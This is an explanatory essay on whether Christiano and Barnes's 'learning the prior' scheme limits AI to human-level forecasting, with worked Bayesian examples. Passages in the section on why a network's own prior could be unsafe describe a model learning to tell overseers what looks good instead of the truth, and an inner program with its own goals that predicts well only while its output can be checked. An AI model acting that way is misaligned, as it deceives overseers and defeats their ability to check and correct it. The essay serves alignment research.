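# Is a system that applies human priors to more data than a person can read limited to human performance?

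## Three reasons a human forecast can be wrong

Some proposals for safe artificial intelligence (AI) would have a machine start from people's judgements of how plausible different hypotheses are, then revise those judgements using far more data than any person could read. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed one such scheme in *Learning the prior* (2020). It starts from a human-endorsed prior, a set of probabilities that comes from people regardless of who or what updates it. A common objection is that such a machine is "capped" at human level, meaning that it can do no better than the people whose judgements it starts from. Assessing this objection requires knowing whose performance sets the limit and what would stop the machine from exceeding it.

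The best-known versions of the objection concern systems that imitate people or seek their approval. David Silver and Richard Sutton are leading researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial, error and feedback. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people has not produced, and probably cannot produce, superhuman intelligence across many important topics. They also write that learning from human ratings usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because a rater who judges an action before anyone has seen its consequences will mark down a good strategy that looks bad, and the system will not learn it. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, and Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026) describes him as arguing that reinforcement learning is the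 only way to an AI that surpasses human knowledge. *Transcendence* (2024), by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, disputes a milder version of the objection. In that version, a model that learns to reproduce the probabilities in human-made data might seem unable to outperform the people who made the data.

A system that starts from a human prior and then learns from recorded outcomes differs from both of these targets. It uses what people find plausible before they see the data, but it need not adopt the conclusions they drew from the small part they had time to read.

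The question matters most for supervising capable AI. Beth Barnes, who developed Christiano's idea with him, explains the problem in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). If a model has learned things its human overseers don't know, it can propose plans that look good to them but have serious bad effects. Training the model to answer questions helps only partly, because people can train it only on questions they can answer themselves, and it may learn to give human-sounding answers even when it could give better ones. The overseers want the answer a person would give after learning from everything the model learned from. If a human prior limited that answer to what people could have worked out unaided, the overseers would be no better off.

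There may also be a trade-off between safety and ability. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced algorithm trained to imitate humans would threaten human extinction. If they are right, and if imitation does limit ability, then anyone who chose imitation for its safety would have to accept that limit. Their conclusion does not automatically apply to a system that takes only its prior from people.

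### Bayes's rule in odds form

A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner gives to hypotheses before taking some data into account. The likelihood is how probable a piece of that data is if a given hypothesis is true. The posterior is the reasoner's probabilities for the hypotheses after taking the data into account. These labels are relative to the data, so the posterior after Monday's data is the prior for Tuesday's.

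Bayes's rule connects them, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. For a hypothesis H and data E, the rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) derives from the definition of conditional probability, is

posterior odds of H = prior odds of H × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false).

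The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much better the hypothesis predicts the data than its negation does.

Suppose a hypothesis is true, but a sensible person initially gives it odds of only 1 to 99. Data then arrive in small items, each 1.1 times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false (for example, 55% compared with 50%). Suppose also that the items are independent, meaning that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, one item gives no information about the next. Each item then multiplies the odds by 1.1. In real data some items would count against the hypothesis, but for simplicity we assume they all support it.

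Bayes' rule is often easier to use with logarithms, which replace multiplication with addition. Arbital's online explanation, *Bayes' rule*, adds the log of the prior odds to the log of the likelihood ratio to get the log of the posterior odds. In natural logarithms, the person in the example starts at −4.60 and each item adds 0.095, so it takes 49 items to reach zero, which represents even odds. The table gives the results for several readers who start from different odds or weigh the items differently.

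| Prior odds | Weight given to each item | Items read | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 99 | full | 20 | 1 to 14.7 | 6.4% |
| 1 to 99 | full | 200 | 1.9 million to 1 | above 99.9999% |
| 1 to 99 | half | 20 | 1 to 38 | 2.6% |
| 1 to 99 | half | 200 | 139 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 1 to 999,999 | full | 20 | 1 to about 149,000 | 0.0007% |
| 1 to 999,999 | full | 200 | 190 to 1 | 99.5% |
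| zero | full | any number | zero | 0% |

### Too little evidence

If a person has time to read 20 items and a machine with the same prior reads 200, the person ends at a probability of about 6.4% and the machine at odds of about 1.9 million to 1. The person has made no mistake, because 6.4% is the right answer given that prior and those 20 items, and more thought would not improve it. The whole difference comes from evidence access, meaning which data a reasoner has seen.

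*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) presents a formal model in which a person and a computer have the same prior. The computer learns about the world only from answers that people have written down. If a single person writes down everything she has observed, without error, the computer ends up with exactly her beliefs and answers every question as she would. In this case, the computer is limited to her performance because both have the same prior and evidence, and neither makes errors in updating.

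A computer that combines what two people know can answer a question that neither can answer for certain, even if its prior is no better than theirs. In Cunningham's example, each answer is a sum of three unknown numbers, and the question determines which are counted as positive and which as negative. Suppose the numbers are 5, 2 and 1. Anna has learned that all three add up to 8, and that the total is 4 when the second is subtracted instead, so she can infer that the second number is 2. Ben also knows the total of 8, and he knows that subtracting the third gives 6, so he can infer that the third number is 1. Neither can say for certain what the first minus the second minus the third is. A computer with both people's information can subtract twice 2 and twice 1 from 8 to get the correct answer, 2.

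People can also have evidence that the machine lacks. If they write down only some of their observations, Cunningham's computer will generally do worse than they do on questions the record doesn't cover. The machine's advantage in the 200-item case depends on its having 200 independent items. If the items came in pairs and the second in each pair repeated the first, they would carry only as much evidence as 100 items, and the correct odds would be 139 to 1. A machine that counted every copy as new evidence would be far too confident.

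### Too little computation

The table also includes the figure of 139 to 1 because some readers draw too little from each item they see. Suppose the items are independent after all, and a reader gives each one half its logarithmic weight, treating a factor of 1.1 as if it were about 1.05. After 20 items, this reader arrives at a probability of 2.6%, while a careful reader arrives at 6.4%. Both have the same prior and evidence, but they differ in how fully they have worked out what the evidence implies. This difference is part of what "computational limit" means here.

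The other part concerns which hypotheses come to mind. A person may never think of a hypothesis that she would find quite plausible if she heard it. Until she thinks of it or hears it, it doesn't affect her forecast, as though she had given it a probability of zero. Having a machine search further, or a colleague suggest the hypothesis, fixes this without changing her standards of plausibility.

Half-weighting slows learning but does not stop it. The half-weight reader needs 97 items rather than 49 to reach even odds, and after 200 items reaches odds of 139 to 1, far ahead of the careful person who stopped at 20. In this example, ten times as much evidence more than makes up for a fairly serious flaw in reasoning. That result depends on these numbers and would not hold for every flaw. For example, a reader who mistook the direction of each item would become more wrong as they read more.

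An error about likelihood can come from faulty computation or from a wrong prior. If a hypothesis clearly implies what data to expect and the reader works it out wrongly, the computation is at fault. But the reader also has a prior about how the data came about, for example whether an instrument is reliable, and if that prior is wrong, the reader can get the likelihood wrong even with flawless reasoning.

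### A bad prior

A forecaster can apply Bayes's rule correctly and still start from a bad prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who has seen a hundred ravens, all black. Her probabilities can be coherent whether those sightings make her more or less confident that the next raven will be black. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while others want further rules but disagree about which. For forecasting, a workable definition of a bad prior is one that gives very little probability to what turns out to be true.

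How much harm a bad prior does depends on the amount of data. If the true hypothesis starts at one in a million instead of one in a hundred, its probability is still less than a thousandth of one per cent after 20 items, but after 200 the odds are 190 to 1 in its favour. Reaching even odds takes about 97 more items than it would with the better prior. A prior of exactly zero never recovers, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. If no other available hypothesis gives the true probabilities, the result is misspecification, and more data cannot make the forecasts right.

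Even if a forecaster gives the true hypothesis a prior above zero, more data won't correct a bad prior when the rival hypotheses fit the data equally well. Barnes describes a set of labelled dog photographs in which every husky is standing on snow. "Husky" could mean a large fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or it could mean a picture with many white pixels in its lower half. Both hypotheses fit the photographs equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and ten thousand more pictures of huskies on snow would not change their relative odds. The label for a husky on grass therefore depends only on the prior. People favour the wolf-like dog and a neural network may well not, so the human prior is the better one here. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes Christiano's complaint that networks use the "wrong universal prior, one that fails to really capture our beliefs".

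Silver and Sutton offer a historical argument for the opposite worry. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have explained it by God. They argue that people had to make hypotheses, run experiments and revise their principles to get beyond each way of thinking. This is a good argument against copying the conclusions of an era, but a much weaker one against human priors, because the people who overturned those conclusions had human priors too. They added new evidence and hypotheses that nobody had thought of before. However, this took them a very long time, and the history cannot rule out truths to which humans would give a probability of zero.

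### Inconsistency

People also answer the same question differently at different times. Suppose the careful reader of 20 items writes down 2.4% before lunch and 10.4% after it. Her prior, her evidence and her method have not changed, and the average of her two answers is the correct 6.4%. Inconsistency, or noise, is variation in a person's judgements of the same case that nothing about the case explains. It is a failure of execution, separate from the three sources above, and a machine that reproduced her average answer would be free of it.

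The first of Cunningham's five ways for an imitator to beat the people it imitates is averaging out their noise, which works because the error of an average is smaller than the average of the errors. The size of the gain varies a great deal. If we score the reader by the squared distance between her forecast and 1, since the hypothesis is true, her two forecasts score 0.878 on average and their mean scores 0.876. The gain is small because nearly all of her error comes from evidence she has not seen, which averaging does not supply. Averaging would not help the half-weight readers either, because they all make the same mistake, and a hundred of them would average 2.6%.

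Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the effect of averaging across many sources. They invented a world of fictional facts, created simulated experts who each believed a random selection of true and false statements about it, and trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. This worked because the experts' errors were spread over many different wrong answers, which usually left the correct answer as the most common one. When the model instead sampled answers in proportion to their probability, it was about as accurate as a single expert. The experiment was designed so that the experts' errors were independent, but Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share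 misconceptions.

Each of those simulated experts held the same false beliefs throughout. Two people may disagree because they have read different things, so differences between people are not always noise. Mistakes in chess are perhaps closer to noise in the strict sense, because a player who knows the right move will sometimes miss it. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on records of chess games and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in the records. They attribute this to sampling that favours the model's most probable moves.

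### Telling the sources apart

We can't tell from the score alone why a machine beat a person. Cunningham cites research going back to the 1950s in which simple regression formulas predicted better than clinical experts who worked from a few facts about each patient. He lists this result under priors, but the experts may have lost through noise, since a formula always gives the same answer to the same inputs. He also knew of no clear case in which a language model beat people because its prior was better. Separating these explanations requires holding some factors fixed while changing another, or measuring them separately.

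Several lines of research try to separate these reasons, with varying success. In experiments of the 1960s, people judged each item of evidence and a computer combined the judgements. This eased a limit on computation but kept the human estimates. Work in Leeds on the diagnosis of abdominal pain compared doctors' estimates of probabilities with probabilities from patient records, which bears on access to evidence. Laboratory methods for recovering people's priors measure the prior directly, and statistical studies of human forecasters divide their error into bias, inconsistency and missing information. With AI forecasters, developers can add search to supply evidence, repeated sampling to reduce noise, or calibration to correct a systematic bias in the probabilities. A program that looks for equations can take its prior from formulas people have written and search many more candidates than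 they could. Requiring a system to write down what it learns in plain language tests a different restriction, because it limits which hypotheses are available. The hardest case is a person whose probability for a hypothesis changes as she thinks about it without new data, because it is unclear where her prior ends and her computation begins.

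## Learning the prior: applying human judgement to data no one can read

In Christiano's scheme, people judge what is plausible, and software updates those judgements using the data. Barnes calls it imitative generalisation because the system copies how a person would apply lessons from old cases to new ones.

The method uses a large data set D of pairs (x, y), where x is a question and y is its known answer. It also uses a set D* of new questions whose answers nobody has yet. In Christiano's example, D comes from forecasts of the last few years, and D* contains questions about the coming years whose answers matter for planning.

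Machine learning practitioners usually fit a neural network to D and then run it on D*. Many different networks would fit D about equally well, and which one training finds depends on technical details, such as whether the procedure favours small weights. These biases act as a prior, although nobody chose them because they seemed plausible.

### Two warm-ups

If D and D* are both small, machine learning is unnecessary. A person can read all of D, learn what she can from it and predict the answer to each question in D*.

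Now suppose that D* contains a million questions but D is still short enough to read. The person can't answer them all, but she can answer a few thousand that she picks at random. A network learns from her forecasts to predict how she would answer the rest. She has already worked out what the past implies about the future, so the network only has to generalize to more questions from the same pool.

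This stops working when D is too large for her to read. She could still forecast a sample of D*, and a network already trained on D could then train further on her forecasts. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, points out in his Alignment Newsletter that this approach adds some human knowledge but never lets her revise her views in light of D.

### When the data are too large to read

Christiano's solution is to give the person a short text, Z, instead of the data, D. Z might be a few pages long, while D might contain billions of examples. Z could include some ways of extrapolating trends, a few background assumptions and estimates of many quantities. Shah calls Z a "background model".

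A computer searches for the best Z, and people guide the search by answering two kinds of question. One is how plausible Z is on its face, before they consider D. The other is how probable answer y would be to question x if everything in Z were true. Since people can't answer these questions for every text and every data point, networks learn to imitate their answers. The search then looks for the Z with the highest value of

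log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z), where the sum runs over all pairs (x, y) in D.

Prior(Z) is the probability people assign to Z before seeing the data. The function f is a network's estimate of the probability a person would assign to answer y if they accepted Z. The formula therefore favours texts that people find plausible and that would have led them to expect the correct answers.

In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, Barnes considers asking people for these probabilities directly unreasonable. Barnes would instead ask them which of two texts is more plausible, or which of two answers is more probable, and train the networks on the comparisons. Christiano likewise notes that a ratio between two priors is enough, because choosing between two texts requires only the difference between their scores.

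After the search selects a text, Z*, people use it to forecast a random sample of D*. Another network learns to imitate those forecasts and forecasts the rest of D*, as in the second warm-up.

The model f learns only to predict what people would say. In the comments on Christiano's post, Charlie Steiner asked what stops f from storing facts about the data internally, where nobody could read them. Christiano replied that f's training never rewards it for matching the recorded answers. Those answers affect only the choice of the text Z, so a useful fact has to be written into Z, where it can change a person's forecast.

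A network asked to make forecasts and explain them could give a sensible explanation that had nothing to do with how it reached its forecasts. The main difference in Christiano's method is that a text scores well only if people who rely on it would have forecast well.

### The independence assumption

The formula is Bayes's rule in logarithms. Under that rule, the posterior probability of Z is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability of all the data given Z. *Notes on Learning the Prior* derives the sum by assuming that the data points are independent. Shah's more exact version of the assumption is that once a person has accepted a particular Z, learning the answer to one question doesn't change her forecast for another. The probability of all the data given Z is then the product of the probabilities of the separate answers, and its logarithm is the sum in the formula.

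This assumption makes the human work feasible, since a person never has to consider more than one data point at a time. But it also requires Z to contain everything that links the questions to one another.

Suppose ten questions in D all depend on who won a certain election, and Z doesn't mention the election. One version of Z leads people to give each correct answer a probability of 60%, and another leads them to give it 50%. The formula treats the ten answers as independent evidence and favours the first version by a factor of 1.2 to the tenth power, or about 6.2. If the election result determines all ten answers, the correct factor is only 1.2. Counting copies of an item as new evidence causes the same overconfidence.

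### Keeping networks on familiar questions

The method still relies on neural networks, whose priors affect how they learn. One commenter asked Christiano whether this just moved the problem back a step. He answered that developers can draw as many samples from D* as they like and that networks do well under those conditions. Such samples are independent and identically distributed (iid), meaning each is a separate draw from the same pool. If a network has seen people's answers to thousands of questions from a pool, its prior has little effect on its answer to a typical remaining question.

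As the search moves to new texts, the networks that help to choose Z also have to keep training on people's judgements of some of those texts. Otherwise the search could drift towards texts that the networks rate highly but people would not.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, objected that a network could still fail in rare cases. Suppose it trains on 10,000 human answers, then answers 100,000 more questions, and gives a catastrophic answer to one question in 100,000 on average. There is about a 90% chance that no such answer appears during training and about a 63% chance that at least one appears in use. Christiano agreed that sampling guarantees only good average quality and that rare failures need some other remedy. But he defended the method by arguing that developers who lack the knowledge in Z can't tell good behaviour from bad, so they don't get the right behaviour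 even on average.

He also accepted that the questions people ask in practice will drift from those used in training. When another commenter asked whether an image classifier built this way could still misclassify adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool it, he said it could. The method is supposed to handle the large shift from D to D*, but it doesn't address these smaller ones.

### Why a network's own prior could be unsafe

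A poor prior makes a network need more data, which may only be inefficient. Christiano calls it a safety problem because it could lead a network to answer questions that nobody can check with what looks best to its overseers instead of what is accurate. Both policies may give the same answers to questions that people can check, so the network's prior determines which one it learns. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains that Christiano thinks pleasing the overseers may well be the simpler policy, because it involves only things people can verify.

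Mistakes in the training data make this worse, as Barnes explained in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research. If people supply 1,000 answers and get ten wrong in predictable ways, a model that reports the truth about the world will differ from the training data ten times, while a model that predicts what people will say will match all 1,000 answers. The evidence therefore favours the second model, even though people want the first.

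Christiano also worries that a network might develop a better prior inside itself. He illustrates this with an idealised learner that gives some probability to every computer program. If the programming language is so clumsy that each character has to appear ten times, the shortest program that describes a complicated data set may first set up a better language and then use it. Similarly, a learner with a poor prior might find that the best predictor is a program that does its own reasoning about what is likely. Such a program could have goals of its own, and might predict well only while that served them, stopping once nobody could check its predictions.

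Christiano considers both problems large obstacles in theory but says it is unclear how serious they are in practice. Shah doubts that a human prior would fully solve them. Training would encourage the system to generalise as people do, but a system that sought power might give human-like answers only as a means to that end. He adds that researchers need a remedy for such hidden goals anyway, and that the remedy might also make an unsafe prior harmless. In that case, building human-like priors into these systems may be unnecessary.

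### Huskies on snow and on grass

In Barnes's husky example, the labellers know roughly what dogs are but can't tell one breed from another, and they have no guidebook. D is a set of labelled photographs in which every husky is on snow, and D* includes some huskies on grass. Z is a set of instructions for labelling the photographs, which may identify huskies either by their wolf-like appearance or by the white lower half of the picture.

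Suppose, using invented numbers, that D contains 200 photographs and that people given either set of instructions would assign a probability of 95% to the correct label for each photograph. Before seeing the photographs, people give the wolf-like description a probability of 1 in 100 and the snow description 1 in 100,000. All logarithms are natural.

| | Wolf-like dog | White lower half |
|---|---|---|
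| Log of the prior | −4.6 | −11.5 |
| Sum of log probabilities over 200 photographs | −10.3 | −10.3 |
| Total score | −14.9 | −21.8 |
| Probability of "husky" for a husky on grass | 95% | 2% |

The wolf-like description wins by 6.9, and the whole of that margin comes from the prior.

Different photographs could outweigh the human prior. Suppose whoever labelled D did use "husky" to mean a snowy scene, and D includes a few photographs of wolf-like dogs on grass labelled "not a husky". That label has a probability of 5% under the wolf-like description and 98% under the snow description, so each such photograph favours the snow description by a factor of about 20, and three of them would outweigh the prior of 1,000 to 1.

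Barnes doesn't claim that anyone needs this method to label dogs, since in practice an employer would give the workers a guidebook or let them study the labelled photographs and take notes. The method becomes useful when the link between appearance and breed is too complicated for people to infer from a few examples. Even then, she warns, people may recognise a breed by pattern-matching that written instructions can't convey well.

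### "Trust the network"

Barnes pointed out on AXRP that the text in Z could also be an instruction to copy the output of a large neural network. A network trained on D would get nearly all of the training answers right, so the instruction would score very well. But the developers would then have their original problem again, because they have no particular reason to trust that network on D*. Barnes therefore needs the human prior to count heavily against such an instruction.

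A fixed penalty would not be enough. Suppose the network in the husky example gives the correct label a probability of 99% instead of 95%. Over 200 photographs, its advantage in the sum is about 8.2, so people would have to consider "trust the network" about 3,800 times less plausible than the wolf-like description to keep it from scoring higher. Over 2,000 photographs, the advantage is about 82, and the required factor has more than 35 digits. As the data grow, the network will outscore the readable description unless the description becomes about as accurate.

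Barnes hopes that whenever someone could extract more understandable structure from the network, a text containing that structure would beat a bare instruction to trust the network. She described this as "sort of doable" but very confusing. The difficulty is finding a form for Z that people can understand and that is nearly as easy to optimise as a neural network.

### One best text or a range of beliefs

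Shah's summary describes the method as finding "Z-best", the single background model with the highest posterior probability, which is called a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. One reader of the newsletter objected that this is not the same as finding the posterior over all possible Zs, and that it would systematically favour texts that are too specific and fit the data too closely.

The difference can be large. Suppose three texts have posterior probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The first implies that an event has a 90% chance of happening, and each of the others implies a 10% chance. Using only the most probable text gives a forecast of 90%, while averaging over all three gives 42%. In the husky example, averaging changes the forecast only from 95% to 94.9%, because the wolf-like description is so much more probable than the alternatives.

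In Christiano's description, Z can express uncertainty, and both he and Barnes say they did not intend it to be a single best guess. For instance, Z might include the statement that R0, the average number of people each infected person infects at the start of an epidemic, is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 3. Christiano's term Prior(Z) then stands for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the beliefs in Z have moved from the person's prior beliefs. The greater the divergence, the lower Z's score.

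Suppose a person initially thinks R0 is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. A text that narrows this to between 2 and 3 loses 2.3 points, the natural logarithm of 10. Narrowing it to between 2.4 and 2.5 loses 4.6 points, and giving an exact value loses infinitely many. The text should therefore become more precise only when its forecasts of D gain more points than the added precision loses, which answers much of the reader's complaint about overfitting.

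Barnes writes that the method with this replacement is equivalent to a correct Bayesian update on all of D. That depends on how the forecasts enter the sum. For example, a person might start with two equally plausible hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 90% of the time or that it does so 10% of the time. If 70 of 100 tosses then come up heads, Bayes's rule makes the 90% hypothesis almost certain. But if she gives that hypothesis a probability of only three in four, she will forecast heads at 70%, which fits the record much better than a forecast of 90%. If the formula scores her overall forecast for each toss, the search will choose the text that leads her to a probability of three in four, not the Bayesian posterior. To get the posterior, the search has to score each hypothesis separately and then average the logarithms. Departing from Bayes's rule improves the forecasts here because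 neither hypothesis is true.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* accepts that the two researchers wanted a full posterior, but says it is hard to see how their written procedure yields anything except a MAP estimate. It cites Christiano's description of the best Z as the set of assumptions, models and estimates that "works best on the historical data". Both readings can be fair, because a search for one best text returns a single object, but that text can come close to a posterior if it describes a range of beliefs. However, nobody has shown how people would judge the divergence between their prior and such a long text, and without that judgement the method returns only a single best guess.

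### Searching for Z

Finding a good text may be harder than training a network. When developers train a network, they can calculate how a tiny change to each weight would affect its errors and adjust all the weights accordingly. They can't do this for words, because a sentence can't change by a tiny amount. There are also 10 to the power of 4,000 possible thousand-word strings with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, although most of them are nonsense.

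Christiano suggests letting people guide the search. They could write candidate texts or propose changes to the current one, and a model could learn to imitate how they explore. The computer would then search within that model's internal representation, where small changes are possible. This depends on the exploration being fairly easy to learn, and on searching within it being no harder than searching among neural networks directly. Christiano found both plausible. If either fails, developers who want the most capable system will have a reason to use an ordinary network instead.

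Length is another difficulty. Barnes thinks a text containing everything a vision model has learned about images would be extremely long, and that it is even less clear how to write instructions that would help a person understand protein folding. Christiano would use amplification or debate to let people work with a Z much longer than they could read. Amplification splits the work among AI assistants, and in debate AI systems argue before a human judge. This does not settle how far the system would go beyond human level.

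Barnes also considers making Z a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. A note might say that a certain unit detects dogs' ears. The search would adjust the network and the notes together so that people found the combination plausible and could use it to label the photographs correctly. If a boat detector were labelled an ear detector, people who relied on the note would make mistakes on the training photographs. Labelling a snow detector a husky detector would cause no mistakes there, so people would have to use their prior to catch the error. A person would be suspicious on seeing that the "husky" unit responded to snow and not to ears, fur or tail.

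This version resembles an approach called microscope AI, which Barnes attributes to the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. The aim is to look inside a trained network, learn what it has learned, and use that knowledge without running the network. Christiano first imagined Z as a huge text that another model would produce piece by piece, but he later commented that Z would probably have to reflect the structure of the ordinary network. If so, much of the difficulty of learning the prior lies in understanding neural networks.

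### A proposal without a direct test

Both researchers acknowledged that much was missing. Barnes called the idea "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and on AXRP she said they had nothing in mind "that actually seems like it would work". She still thought the direction was right and that impractical versions would do roughly the right thing. Christiano was more hopeful about the engineering but wrote that the approach might still fail for fundamental philosophical reasons.

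A direct test would need a data set in which the new questions differ from the old ones in a known way, as the huskies on grass do. Researchers could then compare a network trained on D, people who had not seen D, and people using a Z found by the search. If the people with Z did better than the people without it, Z would contain useful information from D. If the people with Z also beat the network on the new questions but not on the old ones, that would be evidence that the human prior had helped, though it would not rule out that people knew more about dogs to begin with.

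Nobody appears to have published such a test of the whole method. Later pages that link to Barnes's post, the most recent from June 2026, are mostly theoretical essays, newsletters and comments. One comment is about a paper on prompt optimisation, in which a computer searches for written instructions that improve a model's performance. Prompt optimisation tests the search for useful text, but doesn't by itself include people's judgements of how plausible the text is.

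## In what sense such a system is limited to human level

No one has directly tested the limits of learning the prior, so they are a matter of argument. Christiano accepts that the basic method's forecasts would be "human-level" only in "a fairly restrictive sense", since a person who had spent years practising on D would forecast better. Shah concludes in his newsletter summary that the basic method reaches only human performance, which he connects with the small size of Z.

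The system is limited to about the level of people who have read Z. The final network learns to imitate their forecasts, so it can't do much better than they do, except by averaging out their inconsistency. But a person who has read a summary of billions of examples may forecast much better than someone who hasn't, and much worse than someone who has spent years studying the examples themselves. How serious the limit is therefore depends on which people the system is compared with.

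### Four standards of comparison

An unaided person answers the questions in D* from what she already knows. Someone who has read Z has the same general knowledge plus some lessons from D, so he will usually do better. In a December 2021 interview with Filan, the host of AXRP, Christiano gave the example of an AI that has sent a hundred billion emails and may know much better than he does what kind of email gets a reply. If some of what it knows fits on a page, anyone who reads that page will have an advantage over someone who relies on experience alone.

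The system could still do worse than an unaided person. Readers take Z as given, so if a lesson from D is false for the new questions, they may apply it where their own judgement would have been better. The network that imitates them will also make some mistakes. Better texts and better training could reduce these errors, and neither kind of error sets an upper limit on the system's performance.

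A person who has practised on D for years is harder for the system to match. She has seen only part of the data, but she can remember far more than a few pages can hold, and some of what she has learned may be skill she can't write down. The size and form of Z could therefore keep the system below her level.

The third standard is an ideal person who has updated on all of D. She starts with a human prior, considers every hypothesis, works out exactly what each one implies about billions of examples, and forgets nothing. No real person could do this, and on a subject with plenty of informative data she would forecast far better than any human. Only her prior and the contents of D limit her. A system with the same prior and data would fall short of her because its search missed good texts, because no text could express what she had learned, or because people misjudged what the texts implied.

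Finally, on new questions of the same kind as those in D, Christiano wants the system to do at least as well as a neural network fitted directly to D. He told a commenter that beating people was not enough. The network has an advantage because it can store whatever fits the data in billions of weights that nobody has to understand. On questions of a different kind, such as the huskies on grass, the human prior might let the system do better than the network.

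Researchers disagree about how much this last standard matters. Christiano told Filan that he was "really scared" of a world in which safe systems could not compete economically with unsafe ones. He said some of his colleagues were less worried, because they expected people to accept slightly slower or less capable AI if the alternative might destroy the world.

### Why practice can beat a short text

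Suppose a forecaster has to know how often some event happens in each of 5,000 towns, and no rule summarises the rates. After years of practice, she knows every rate to the nearest percentage point. Each rate has 101 possible values, so it takes about 6.7 bits to specify, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Altogether she remembers about 33,000 bits.

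A colleague has the same prior but only a thousand-word text, written with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The text can convey at most about 13,300 bits, even if every possible string of words has its own agreed meaning. So he can't match her on every town, even though the computer that chose his text had access to all of D.

A longer text would close this gap without any change to the prior. It would need about 2,500 words in an ideal code, and in practice a table with 5,000 rows would be enough. The prior can't explain the gap, because both people have the same one. Access to evidence can't explain it either, because the search used at least as much data as she did.

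The form of Z can matter as much as its length. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* imagines a blind person who has to label photographs of dogs. If she had only a text to follow, she would have to go through each picture pixel by pixel and calculate where the edges were. The task would be much easier with a network whose labelled parts detected floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats, because the network would do the visual processing for her. Her prior beliefs about dogs are the same in both cases. Sighted people face a milder version of this problem when they learn to recognise breeds, and Barnes suggests adding diagrams to Z for them.

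### What more data can correct

A human prior can still cause errors by favouring the wrong text. The amount of data needed to correct this is roughly

number of items ≈ ln(prior odds against the better text) / average log-likelihood advantage per item.

The better text's advantage on one item is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is negative when the outcome is more likely under the worse text. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and people read one text as implying a probability of 70% and another as implying 50%. The better text gains ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.336, each time the event happens and loses 0.511 each time it doesn't. Its average gain is 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511, or 0.082 per item.

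| Prior odds against the 70% text | Logarithm of the odds | Items needed to reach even odds, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 4.6 | 56 |
| 1 million to 1 | 13.8 | 168 |
| 1 billion to 1 | 20.7 | 252 |
| 10 to the power of 100, to 1 | 230.3 | about 2,800 |

Strong prejudice against the better text adds surprisingly little to the number of items needed, because that number depends on the logarithm of the odds. It also depends on luck. With prior odds of a million to one against it, the better text has only about an even chance of being ahead after 168 items, but less than a 1% chance of still being behind after 400. If the two texts made almost the same forecasts, with an average advantage of only one millionth, overcoming those odds would take about 14 million independent items, which is still a small part of a data set with billions of examples. If the advantage is exactly zero, as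 with the two descriptions of huskies on snow, no amount of the same data will help.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general version of this result in 1962. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains it with a sceptic and an optimist who watch the same coin being tossed. The sceptic at first expects heads on 11% of tosses and the optimist on 89%, but neither rules out any frequency between 0% and 100%.

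By the theorem, if the optimist gives some probability to everything the sceptic considers possible, the sceptic must be certain that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event will shrink to zero. This includes events that depend on an endless series of tosses. If the condition also holds the other way round, the optimist must also be certain that the difference will shrink to zero. They don't have to agree at the start about how probable anything is.

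In QuantEcon's simulation, the coin landed heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, the two forecasts for the next toss differed by only about one percentage point, but their probabilities for some more distant events still differed by 23 points, down from 99. By the lecture's approximation, it would take about 340,000 tosses to reduce that gap to one point. People can therefore agree about the next case long before they agree about everything that might follow.

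We can apply the theorem to accuracy by putting the true process in the sceptic's place. The optimist's forecasts then approach the true probabilities as long as she initially gave some probability to everything that could happen. Even the simulated coin doesn't meet this demanding condition, because a smooth prior gives zero probability to the long-run frequency being exactly 65%. QuantEcon explains that the two people's beliefs converge in this case because of a different result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which both posteriors come to resemble the same narrow bell curve around the observed frequency.

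For an ideal reasoner, a human prior that gives the truth a nonzero probability usually delays learning but doesn't permanently limit it, provided the data can distinguish between the hypotheses. No evidence can raise a prior of zero, so two people whose priors rule out each other's views may never agree. These results concern further data from the same process. If the questions in D* come from a different process, agreement about D may not carry over to them.

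### When every available text is wrong

Now suppose that the event still happens 70% of the time, but people read every available text as implying either 50% or 90%. Both forecasts are wrong by 20 percentage points. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much log-probability each loses per item, on average, compared with the true frequency:

- for 50%, 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.082;
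- for 90%, 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.154.

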